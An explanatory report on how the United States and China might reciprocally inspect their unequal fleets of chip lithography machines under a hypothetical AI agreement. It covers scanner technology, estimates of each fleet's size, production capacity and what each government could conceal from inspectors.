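# Reciprocal inspection of unequal US and Chinese lithography fleets

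## What are lithography machines, and why would an AI agreement inspect them?

A lithography machine, or scanner, uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Chip factories, known as fabs, need scanners to make every modern processor, and the processors that train and run advanced AI systems require some of the most precise scanners on the market. If the United States and China ever agreed to limit AI, each could check the other's compliance partly by inspecting its scanners to learn how many AI chips it could be making. Under reciprocal inspection, each country accepts on its own soil what it asks of the other. No such agreement exists, and the two countries are poorly matched for one because American fabs import their scanners from the Netherlands and Japan, while China both imports scanners and has companies that build them, partly in secretive development programmes.

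### How a scanner prints a chip

A chip is a stack of patterned layers, which the fab prints one at a time. The fab first coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography scanner then shines light through a mask, a plate that carries one layer's pattern, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. The scanner moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy beside the first, according to *Lithography principles* by ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for advanced scanners. Other machines etch the pattern into the material underneath or lay down new material, and the wafer returns for its next layer. VerWey (2024), in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*, compares the process to developing a photograph and notes that a fab repeats it dozens of times to complete the circuit.

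Two types of scanner matter most for AI chips. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). The light passes through a column of lenses and then through a thin layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm, which is much harder to produce and steer. A laser vaporises 50,000 droplets of tin every second, and the hot tin gives off the light. Air and glass both absorb it, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and be steered by mirrors instead of lenses. ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has barred their export to China since 2019, so immersion DUV is the most capable type that China may import.

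The gap between the two types follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the smallest feature the machine can print. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect and focus. The factor k1 covers everything else in the process. Engineers work to lower it, but its physical minimum is 0.25.

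ASML's *Lenses and mirrors* supplies the apertures: 1.35 for the best immersion machines, which could not get past 1 without the water, and 0.33 for the standard EUV machine. At the physical limit of k1, the two cases come out as follows:

- Immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm
- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10 nm

The EUV machine's wavelength is fourteen times shorter, which more than offsets its aperture being about four times smaller. ASML's newest EUV model raises the aperture to 0.55, lowering the resolution limit to about 6 nm.

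### Printing fine chips with a coarser machine

"7 nm" is a trade name for a generation of chips, and nothing on the chip need measure 7 nm. *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the finest wires repeat every 40 nm in the 7 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for most of the industry's leading designers. Each wire and each gap is about 20 nm wide, which an EUV machine can print in one exposure. To do the same, an immersion machine would need a k1 of 0.14, well below what physics allows.

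Multi-patterning gets round this. Suppose a chip design needs a wire every 40 nm. The immersion machine cannot print wires less than about 72 nm apart in a single exposure, so the fab first prints every second wire, 80 nm apart, and etches this pattern. It then coats the wafer again, shifts the pattern sideways by 40 nm and prints the missing wires in the gaps.

```
Wanted:           |  |  |  |  |  |  |  |
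First exposure:   |     |     |     |
Second exposure:     |     |     |     |
```

Fabs can go further with a variant called self-aligned quadruple patterning, in which they deposit thin films along the sides of each printed line and use the films as new lines. SemiAnalysis calculated that an immersion machine could use this method to reach the 28 nm wire spacing of TSMC's 5 nm process at a k1 of 0.391, well above the limit. Optics alone therefore will not prevent a country with immersion machines from advancing beyond 7 nm. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, was already selling 7 nm chips in 2022 without EUV machines.

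Cost holds such a country back, because each wafer takes more machine time. According to *The Lithography Loophole*, by Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (2026), a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a dozen or so of its layers are fine enough to need two to four exposures each on an immersion machine. With 80 steps and 12 such layers as round numbers, the total rises to between 92 and 116 exposures. The paper estimates a larger proportional increase in machine time, with each wafer taking one and a half to two times the scanner hours that TSMC spends with EUV.

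Each repeated exposure also has to line up almost exactly with the last. ASML's better immersion machines align one layer to another within about 1.5 nm, and a much larger error can ruin the chip. More exposures create more chances for error, which lowers the yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's and has a yield as low as 20 percent. At that yield, a fab needs four wafers to get as many working chips as a fab with an 80 percent yield gets from one. A government that wants AI chips badly enough can pay these costs, though a company selling phones would struggle to.

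### From scanners to computing power

An inspector who knows what scanners a country has can estimate how much AI hardware it can make. The scanners determine how many exposures the country can make in a year. Dividing that number by the exposures each wafer needs gives the number of wafers, and multiplying by the working chips on each wafer gives the number of processors. The processors go into accelerators, the modules that do the arithmetic in AI data centres. The number and speed of the accelerators determine the total computing power.

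A rough, illustrative calculation shows how many AI accelerators one scanner could support. Fedasiuk and Torres put the maximum for a common ASML immersion model at 2.4 million exposures a year, assuming it runs nonstop. At 100 exposures per wafer, that is 24,000 wafers. Suppose that each wafer holds 60 large AI processors, that one in five works, and that each accelerator uses two. One scanner would then support about 144,000 accelerators a year.

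No machine runs without stopping, so the true figure must be lower. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2023 that the hundred-odd DUV machines then at SMIC could make well over 100,000 7 nm wafers a month if all were used for that. This is roughly 1,000 wafers per machine per month, or half the ceiling, which halves the result to about 70,000 accelerators per scanner a year. Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, reportedly shipped 800,000 accelerators in 2025, so on these assumptions a dozen well-run scanners could do the lithography for a year of its output. The assumptions about chip size and yield could easily be off by a factor of two. Even so, inspectors would have to find only hundreds of scanners, compared with millions of accelerators.

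Scanners are also harder to hide than chips. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, and VerWey describes it travelling in 40 containers, on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Immersion machines are smaller, but their optics alone stand more than 1.2 metres tall and weigh over a tonne.

Few companies make advanced lithography machines. ASML makes every EUV machine and ships about 90 percent of immersion machines, and its established rival in immersion is Nikon of Japan. Their sales records would therefore list nearly every advanced machine ever exported.

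The machines also depend on their makers long after delivery. Fedasiuk and Torres write that immersion machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, and that ASML often does this work on site in China. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a US congressional committee, McGuire (2025) judged that China likely could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. McGuire was arguing for tighter export controls, which the claim supports. Fedasiuk and Torres, who want the same controls, report that Chinese engineers have been building their own tools for getting 7 nm chips out of older ASML equipment, so China's dependence on ASML, though real, may be shrinking. While it lasts, engineers from a third country will regularly work on the machines that an inspector would want to see.

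### What a count of scanners would miss

Most scanners are not used to make AI chips. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines in 2024, of which only 129 were immersion models, and even those print chips for phones, cars and much else. McGuire calls DUV machines the workhorses that pattern most layers of every modern chip. A count of scanners therefore gives an upper limit on a country's AI chips, and the true number could be far lower. To narrow the range, an inspector would have to learn what each machine prints. SemiAnalysis observed that Western governments did not know which generation of chip the DUV machines already in China were making, although Western and Japanese companies had supplied the machines.

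Scanners also don't divide clearly into those that matter and those that don't. SemiAnalysis calculates that even a "dry" DUV machine, which works without the water layer, could reach the 40 nm wire spacing of a 7 nm chip through quadruple patterning, at a k1 of 0.385. Making processors this way would be expensive, but an agreement that covered only immersion and EUV machines would still allow it.

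Lithography is also only one of the steps that can limit chip production. Fedasiuk and Torres name three bottlenecks for China's AI chips: making the processors, making the memory that supplies them with data, and packaging the two together into an accelerator. A country short of memory could have idle lithography machines and still produce few accelerators.

Stockpiles cause the opposite error. Most of the accelerators that Huawei shipped in 2025 contained processors from wafers that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect. An inspector could have watched every scanner in China that year without seeing those wafers being made. Scanner inspection can help check future production, but an agreement would need other checks for chips that already exist.

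### Where US–China talks stand

US-Chinese diplomacy has not come close to lithography inspections. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. The last official one took place in May 2024, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xi's state visit to the United States in September added some detail to the plan. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the same forum the Super Intelligence Dialogue, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Before the September meeting, The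 Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue's planned work includes sharing methods for testing AI systems.

That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Euronews reported that Trump rejected global regulation of AI (*Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge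 of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. Thorbecke (2026) argued in a 1 December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that safety is becoming harder to treat as a side issue within China's AI industry.

As of early December 2026, the two governments have a forum, an incident channel and some broad statements of intent. None of these gives either country's officials access to the other's fabs, and neither government is required to give the other even a list of its scanners.

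Suppose the United States and China agreed that each may inspect the other's lithography machines. Chinese inspectors could use the sales records of the Dutch and Japanese makers as a checklist, because American fabs import all their machines. American inspectors could do the same for China's imported machines, but those records would not cover the ones that Chinese companies build.

Chinese lithography machines are still weak. McGuire judged in November 2025 that a fab with only Chinese equipment could probably make nothing finer than 90 nm chips, a generation that first went on sale in 2004. But SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion machine designed for 28 nm chips, so a domestic fleet that matters little now could matter much more during the life of an agreement. To check that fleet, American inspectors would have to trust China's declarations or ask to enter the workshops and laboratories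 where the machines are being developed. If China let them in, it would be opening up a strategic programme, while the US would be opening up fabs full of foreign machines that their makers had already recorded.

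## How do the US and Chinese fleets of lithography machines differ?

American fabs have EUV machines, but according to ASML, China has none. China has several hundred imported immersion machines, about half of them bought in 2024 and 2025, and its own companies have begun to build a few more. Neither government publishes a list of the machines in its country, so analysts estimate both fleets from sales figures, leaks and company announcements. They have studied the Chinese fleet more closely because the debate over export controls depends on its size.

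### Machines in American fabs

Four companies account for most of the advanced chipmaking running or planned in the US. Intel develops its manufacturing processes in Oregon and makes chips there and in Arizona. It prints its newest processors with EUV and was the first chipmaker to install ASML's 0.55-aperture EUV machine. TSMC's first Arizona fab began making 4 nm chips with EUV in late 2024. Samsung has made chips in Austin, Texas, since the 1990s and has been building a more advanced fab in nearby Taylor. Micron makes memory in Virginia and is expanding in Idaho, though most of its production is in Asia.

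Older fabs, such as those of GlobalFoundries and Texas Instruments, supply chips for cars, industrial equipment and weapons. They rely on dry DUV and older immersion machines, some of their equipment dating from the 1990s. Nikon and its Japanese rival Canon matter more in these fabs than at the leading edge. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation of the big equipment makers, puts ASML's share of the whole lithography market at about 83 percent and notes that the two Japanese companies have a significant share of the machines for older chips. Intel also kept buying Nikon's immersion machines after most of its rivals had settled on ASML. A checklist of the American fleet would therefore need Japanese sales records as well as Dutch ones.

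ASML reports its sales by region, so its figures can't show how many machines each country has. It has made 340 EUV machines and decommissioned 26, according to The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* (2026). That leaves 314 worldwide, which is an upper limit for any one country. Fabs in Taiwan and South Korea have most of those, so the American total is probably well under half.

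The makeup of the US fleet depends on whether it is defined by location or by ownership. Many of the best machines in the United States belong to TSMC, which is Taiwanese, or Samsung, which is South Korean. Intel has fabs in Ireland and Israel, and Micron has them in Japan, Taiwan and Singapore. A count by location includes TSMC's Arizona machines but not Intel's Irish ones, while a count by owner does the reverse.

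The United States also has its own lithography projects, though none supplies a production fab. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* mentions two start-ups. xLight is developing a particle accelerator to supply light to ASML's scanners, and Substrate is trying to build a machine that prints with X-rays. Both are at an early stage, but Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask about them if Americans wanted to see Chinese laboratories.

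### Imported machines in China

Published figures for China's imported DUV machines run from 90 to 600. Most of the spread comes from counting different things over different years.

The lowest figure, about 90 machines, covers only 2024. The American Enterprise Institute calculated it by multiplying the 129 immersion machines that ASML shipped worldwide that year by 70 percent, China's share of ASML's immersion sales according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. If the 70 percent is a share of revenue, the number of machines could be slightly different. The calculation also implies that ASML shipped about 39 immersion machines to all other countries combined that year, so American fabs cannot have added more than that.

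The AI Futures Project writes that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, a figure that almost certainly counts only immersion machines. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained data from ASML, found that China received a majority of both ASML's immersion machines and its dry machines in 2024. That means China received at least 188 of that year's 374 DUV machines, more than the AI Futures Project's figure for all four years.

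The Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which wants to ban all exports of immersion machines to China, estimates that 343 have been delivered there. Tom's Hardware reported the figure in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026), and press references to "roughly 340" machines probably come from this estimate. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) reports that it covers deliveries from 2012 to early 2026, and gives the Centre's estimate for 2025 as 89 machines of ASML's most common model.

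These estimates fit together. Counting immersion machines only:

- 2025: 89, from the Centre
- 2024: 90, from the American Enterprise Institute
- 2021 to 2023: 90, which is the AI Futures Project's 180 minus the 90 for 2024
- 2012 to 2020: 74, the number needed to reach 343

The last line is a remainder, so it also includes other models delivered in 2025 and anything that arrived in early 2026. The sum therefore cannot prove the estimates right, but it does show that they can be reconciled without any of them being badly wrong.

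WinFuture notes that it is unclear how many of the machines delivered to China are still running. *Lithography War* (lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that 350 are. Its writer, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, opposes the American bill to ban sales and servicing, arguing that it would leave China with the machines to take apart. The agreement between opponents in the policy debate on the size of the fleet is mildly reassuring, though the later figure may derive from the earlier one.

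Two other numbers are easy to confuse with these. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023) includes a correction from ASML, which said the 600 was a mistranslation of the number of DUV machines it aimed to be able to make each year for the whole world. The 340 EUV machines that ASML has made are separate from the 340-odd immersion machines in China.

The Centre's breakdown by model is more useful to an inspector than its total. Of the 343 machines, 270 are ASML's NXT:1980i, 22 are the newer NXT:2050i and six are the NXT:2000i. The other 45 are presumably older models. The NXT:1980i can align layers printed on different machines to within 2.5 nm, which is accurate enough for multi-patterning at 7 nm. ASML released the first version in 2015, but the Centre estimates that China bought 179 of them in 2024 and 2025, for more than €11.6 billion. The typical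 immersion machine in China is therefore fairly new, though its design is more than ten years old. WinFuture cautions that ASML's published accounts are not detailed enough to confirm these purchases.

The main owners of the Chinese fleet are SMIC and Hua Hong, which make chips for other companies, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The state owns much of the industry. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that state-owned enterprises accounted for 69 percent of five leading equipment makers' revenue from China in 2024. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC also have fabs in China, and it is unclear whether the 343 includes their machines.

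Nobody seems to have a good total for dry machines. ASML shipped 245 in 2024, and most went to China, so China gained at least 123 that year. It also took most of the dry machines ASML sold in 2023. The dry fleet is probably larger than the immersion fleet, and quadruple patterning makes it unsafe for an agreement to ignore dry machines.

The evidence that China has no ASML EUV machines comes largely from ASML itself. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied this, and Gilli, Gilli and colleagues observed in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026) that no supporting evidence was public. ASML says it knows where every EUV machine is, monitors them online and is the only company able to move them. The Economist reported that many industry experts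 doubt that a whole machine reached China, while some think that components could have. For now, the best estimate is that China has no complete ASML EUV machines. It does have its own prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, which has reportedly made no working chips.

China's imports have slowed, though less than ASML's percentages suggest. China accounted for 41 percent of the company's machine sales in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects about 20 percent of its total sales in 2026 to come from China. But ASML's total revenue is growing fast. In July the company forecast €43 to €45 billion for the year. A fifth of that is about €9 billion, compared with nearly $12 billion from China in 2024. Both amounts for China include servicing as well as machines.

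### Machines that Chinese companies build

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, or SMEE, has led China's lithography effort since 2002. The most advanced scanner it offers, the SSA600, is a dry machine for 90 nm chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that it was in mass production in May 2025, but the AI Futures Project says SMEE has not sold any commercially since building a prototype in 2011. Perhaps SMEE can make the machine but fabs do not want it. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a Chinese-built scanner in its fab.

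SMEE announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no fab is known to use it. A government contract from December 2025 is better evidence of what the company can deliver. It specifies a dry machine that aligns layers to within 15 nm, six times the error of the NXT:1980i.

In February 2025 SMEE spun off part of its business as AMIES Technology. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade restrictions, found that AMIES has since received rights to several thousand SMEE patents and bought two SMEE subsidiaries. The companies share two direct owners and some board members. In 2022 the United States put SMEE on its Entity List, which restricts purchases of American technology, but the restrictions did not extend to AMIES. An inspection agreement that listed companies by name would have the same weakness, because a listed maker could move its work to an unlisted one. Defining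 the covered machines by what they can do would avoid this.

A careless definition of "lithography machine" could also distort a count. In August 2025 AMIES delivered its 500th stepper, a lithography machine that exposes one area of the wafer at a time without scanning across it. That is more machines than China's entire imported immersion fleet, but AMIES builds them mainly for packaging, where the patterns are far coarser than on the chips themselves. They cannot print an AI processor. An inspector might still want to list them separately, because packaging is one of the bottlenecks in making accelerators.

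A new Chinese immersion machine could change the balance. In late July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making the machines, citing two people familiar with the matter. The plan is for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. "Mass production" overstates this output, since ASML ships about 130 immersion machines a year. The first units are due to go to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing.

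Of the several companies linked to the machine, Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group is the most likely maker. Reuters named the company, which is state-owned and was founded in August 2023, one day after the first report on the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* says the identification rests on one anonymous source. Aishengna is thought to have taken over engineers from SMEE and another Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng.

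Yuliangsheng's parent company is SiCarrier, a Shenzhen equipment maker spun out of Huawei. SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng immersion machine since 2025, and Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three by the end of that year. Aishengna's machine is described similarly, as one that prints 28 nm chips with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. It may well be a later version of the same design, but no public evidence confirms this or rules it out. Sources also disagree on the code name "Mount Everest", which Tom's Hardware applies to the immersion scanner and the AI Futures Project to EUV work.

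If all these reports are right and the 2027 target is met, China will have 28 home-built immersion machines by the end of that year, under a tenth of its immersion fleet. The target looks ambitious because, according to Tom's Hardware, many critical components still come from Japan and supply delays have held 2026 output to about five machines. Since the end of 2025, China has required new fab capacity to use at least 50 percent domestic equipment, so the makers will have customers.

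The AI Futures Project expects large-scale use of Chinese immersion machines for 7 nm chips only in the mid-2030s. One of its methods starts from Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype, which it considers comparable to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML then took eight years to produce a machine capable of 7 nm, and TSMC took another three to begin commercial production. The same pace would give a date between 2033 and 2036 for China. This estimate is rough because it relies on one company's history, and China can copy solutions that ASML had to discover. The forecasters also say that AI help with engineering makes the timing much more uncertain. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has predicted fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030. Either date could arrive while an inspection agreement signed now is still in force.

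### The two fleets side by side

| | In US fabs | In Chinese fabs |
|---|---|---|
| EUV | ASML machines; US total unpublished, with at most 314 in service worldwide | None, according to ASML |
| Imported immersion | ASML and Nikon; total unpublished | Mostly ASML; about 343 delivered since 2012 |
| Imported dry DUV | ASML, Nikon and Canon; total unpublished | Same makers; total unknown, but at least 123 from ASML in 2024 alone |
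| Home-built immersion | None | Reportedly three from Yuliangsheng by late 2025 and about five from Aishengna in 2026 |
| Other home-built | None in production fabs | Older SMEE machines; more than 500 AMIES steppers, mainly for packaging |
| Main owners | Intel, Micron, TSMC, Samsung, GlobalFoundries, Texas Instruments | SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT, YMTC; some foreign companies |
| Age | EUV mostly from 2017 onwards; some dry machines from the 1990s | About half of the immersion machines date from 2024–25; dry machines vary widely |

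### From machines to wafers

The table cannot show how many chips either fleet can make. A formula extends the earlier estimate for a single scanner to a whole fleet:

Annual wafers = machines × wafers per hour × hours in a year × utilisation ÷ exposures per wafer

"Wafers per hour" is the number of wafers a machine can expose in an hour if each wafer is exposed once. Utilisation is the share of the year that the machine spends exposing wafers.

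Take the 90 or so immersion machines that China bought in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute gives their speed as 275 to 330 wafers per hour. Using the lower speed, and assuming 70 percent utilisation and 60 immersion exposures per wafer:

90 × 275 × 8,760 × 0.70 ÷ 60 ≈ 2.5 million wafers a year

This is an illustrative ceiling. It assumes that the machines keep to their rated speed, that all 90 make 7 nm chips and that no other equipment holds them up. It also assumes that dry machines print the coarser layers, because a 7 nm chip made without EUV needs roughly 100 exposures in all. The result falls quickly with less generous inputs:

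| Assumptions for the same 90 machines | Wafers a year |
|---|---|
| 70% utilisation, 60 exposures | 2.5 million |
| 70% utilisation, 100 exposures | 1.5 million |
| 50% utilisation, 100 exposures | 1.1 million |
| 70% utilisation, 60 exposures, but only a third of the machines on 7 nm chips | 0.8 million |

SemiAnalysis's estimate for SMIC, about 1,000 wafers per machine per month, gives 1.1 million for 90 machines, in line with the third row.

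Even the lowest of these figures is far more than Huawei plans to use. Its target for 2026 is 1.6 million processors, according to the American Enterprise Institute. Assuming, as before, that each wafer holds 60 processors and one in five works, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers, or 5 percent of the ceiling for a single year's purchases. Lithography machines alone evidently do not limit Huawei's output. It depends much more on how many scanners SMIC assigns to AI processors, SMIC's yield and the supply of memory than on how many scanners China has.

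The formula also shows why machines in the two fleets are not equivalent. The fine layers of a 7 nm chip take about a dozen exposures with EUV and between 24 and 48 with immersion machines alone. Two countries with the same number of scanners could therefore differ greatly in how many AI chips they can make.

The Chinese-built machines are even harder to compare, because nobody has published their speed or accuracy. Suppose that 25 of them expose 100 wafers an hour at 40 percent utilisation, and that each wafer needs 100 exposures. They would process about 88,000 wafers a year. The same number of ASML machines, at 275 an hour and 70 percent, would process about 420,000. These inputs are guesses, but they show how a declaration listing only the number of machines could overstate China's home-built capacity by a factor of five. The declaration also would not show any increase in capacity if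 the machines later improved.

### American chips made in Taiwan

Most of the relevant scanners on the American side are abroad, which is the largest distortion there. Nvidia and AMD design AI processors but own no fabs, so they contract the manufacturing to TSMC, which does most of it in Taiwan. South Korean companies supply much of the memory in the finished accelerators, and the first AI processors from TSMC's Arizona fab still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Chinese inspectors who visited every scanner in the United States would therefore see only a small part of the production behind American AI.

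China's position is almost the reverse. Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 and now has to rely mainly on fabs inside China. China's large immersion fleet has not made up for this. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that China has 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the US-led chip industry, which includes Taiwan and South Korea. The think tank wants tighter controls and has no obvious reason to understate China's capacity. Comparing only the machines on each country's own soil would miss most of this gap and could even make China look stronger.

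Some of China's computing power also comes from scanners outside the country. The Trump administration has agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 AI chips to China, and The Economist notes that only some of the latest EUV machines, all of them outside China, can make these chips. But Washington can stop such sales, whereas American companies order chips from TSMC as a normal part of the industry's business.

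Counting Taiwan's machines in the US fleet would measure capacity more accurately, but the United States has no authority to open TSMC's Taiwanese fabs to Chinese inspectors. Beijing also claims Taiwan as part of China, so it would be unlikely to sign a document that listed the island's fabs as part of an American fleet.

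## What could each side hide, and how likely is it to be found?

Under an agreement, each government would give the other a declaration listing its lithography machines, and inspectors would have to judge whether the list was complete. Four things could be missing from it:

- an imported machine that its owner has moved or put into storage
- the true ability of a machine that its owner has upgraded
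- a home-built machine that the government never declared
- a research prototype, which makes no chips for sale but could lead to machines that do

China could more easily hide domestically built machines because it has companies making them. The United States would find it hard to hide scanners, but it could keep inspectors away from classified work and rely on production in allied countries.

### Imported machines

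The maker of an imported scanner knows who bought it, so a government would struggle to deny that the machine exists. If ASML's records listed 343 immersion machines delivered to China and the Chinese declaration listed 323, China would have to explain 20 missing serial numbers. Chinese inspectors could likewise check an American declaration against the records of ASML, Nikon and Canon. Some gaps would have innocent causes, such as scrapping or resale, but inspectors would know which machines to ask about.

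EUV machines are the hardest to hide, because ASML monitors them online and customers need its help to move them. According to Silicon Canals' *ASML in Veldhoven ships each EUV lithography machine in roughly 250 crates*, about once a year each machine also needs a new collector mirror, which gathers the light from the tin plasma. Anyone who stole a machine would soon need a part that very few companies can make.

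Hawkins and Leonard report in *US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool* that ASML described this tracking in a document it circulated in Washington in spring 2026 to answer an American accusation. In meetings that began in April, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's leaders he was concerned that one of the company's EUV machines had reached China. Other senior officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, along with components that could go into them. They would not show this evidence or say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine. Silicon Canals describes the claim about parts as a later narrowing of the accusation, but Hawkins and Leonard included both claims in their original story, so perhaps different officials believed different things.

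In *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, Shah, Dey and Peverieri quote ASML's reply that it had never shipped China an EUV machine or any component "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". That wording would not cover a general-purpose part that fits an EUV machine, so ASML's denial and the officials' claim about components could both be true.

The claim that a whole EUV machine reached China looks weak. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) notes that American officials had raised the suspicion before, also without producing evidence. Asia Times quotes a Chinese columnist who suggests that Washington may have mistaken DUV equipment or parts for an EUV machine, or wanted to put pressure on ASML. The claim that EUV parts reached China is more plausible. Engineers working on China's own EUV prototype reportedly buy ASML parts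 second-hand through intermediaries, so parts could reach China without ASML sending them.

The episode is discouraging for inspection agreements. ASML tracks its EUV machines closely, yet its records did not satisfy Washington. ASML also could not respond to evidence it was not allowed to see. Inspectors could have helped by visiting the 26 decommissioned machines, which presumably no longer send ASML data.

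Immersion machines are easier to lose track of than EUV machines, because the tracking claims in ASML's document cover only EUV and older DUV machines are resold. Potkin's December 2025 Reuters investigation, *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West*, found that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as that October. The original sales record proves that such a machine exists but not where it is now. ASML might notice that a machine had dropped out of its service schedule, but this clue is getting weaker because Chinese fabs have been turning to third-party engineers and grey-market parts, according to Tom's Hardware.

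### Upgraded machines

A correct count can still mislead if the machines have been modified since ASML delivered them. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese fabs have improved their immersion machines, notably the NXT:1980i, with second-hand parts. These include lenses, sensors and an upgraded stage, the platform that holds and moves the wafer. The newspaper's unnamed sources said the modified machines align chip layers more precisely and have helped the fabs make more AI chips.

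The NXT:1980i makes up most of China's immersion fleet, so even a modest improvement to it could matter. Suppose better alignment raised the yield of a fab's AI processors from 20 to 25 percent. The fab would get a quarter more working chips from the same wafers, as if it had bought a quarter more scanners, but an inspector who only counted machines would see no change.

To find an upgrade, inspectors would have to compare a machine's parts with the maker's record of what it shipped, or measure the machine's performance. This would be easier in the United States, where fabs can buy upgrades from ASML, which would have a record of them. In China, the fabs that have used second-hand parts may be the only ones that know which machines have changed.

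### Home-built machines

Second-hand parts may also be going into Chinese scanners. In *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's immersion machine, which SMIC is testing, contains projection lenses from the German optics maker Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so if the report is right, the lenses may have come from dismantled ASML machines. A scanner could then disappear from the imported fleet and its lens end up in a Chinese machine, so inspectors would need to track lenses as well as scanners.

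Outsiders know about the newest Chinese scanners mainly from leaks, because there are no foreign sales records. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reports that Aishengna, the likely maker, has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations. Company and recruitment records show that it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. If China declared five home-built immersion machines, other governments might have secret intelligence to check that number against, but the public would have only these reports.

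Inspectors would still have ways to find an undeclared machine. Japanese companies would know which components they had sold for it, at least where they sold directly. Their records will become less useful as Chinese companies learn to make the components themselves. The machine also has to be in a fab to make chips, and China's main chipmakers are well known. Stanciuc quotes Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, who says that China's DUV effort needs thousands of vendors and customers to work together, with Huawei managing the project. Having so many participants makes a leak more likely.

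### Research prototypes

China's EUV prototype in Shenzhen is the best-documented secret lithography project. Two people with knowledge of the project told Potkin that former ASML engineers had finished the machine in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's designs. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor. By December 2025 it was producing EUV light but had made no working chips. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that it had not yet exposed a wafer.

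Potkin's sources said the government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the researchers have struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those Zeiss makes for ASML. They have salvaged parts from older ASML machines and reportedly used export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment.

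Chinese sources have partly confirmed the story. Asia Times notes that a commentary in the Communist Party-aligned newspaper Global Times criticised the Reuters report without disputing that the prototype existed. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing its own EUV lithography. Neither statement confirms the details of the Shenzhen machine.

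Other Chinese teams are working on EUV more openly. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a 15-watt light source with a claimed 90 percent of its parts made in China. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's production machines use about 600 watts, so a 15-watt machine with similar optics and photoresist would need about 40 times as long to expose each wafer. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached around 100 watts with a different design, according to Tom's Hardware.

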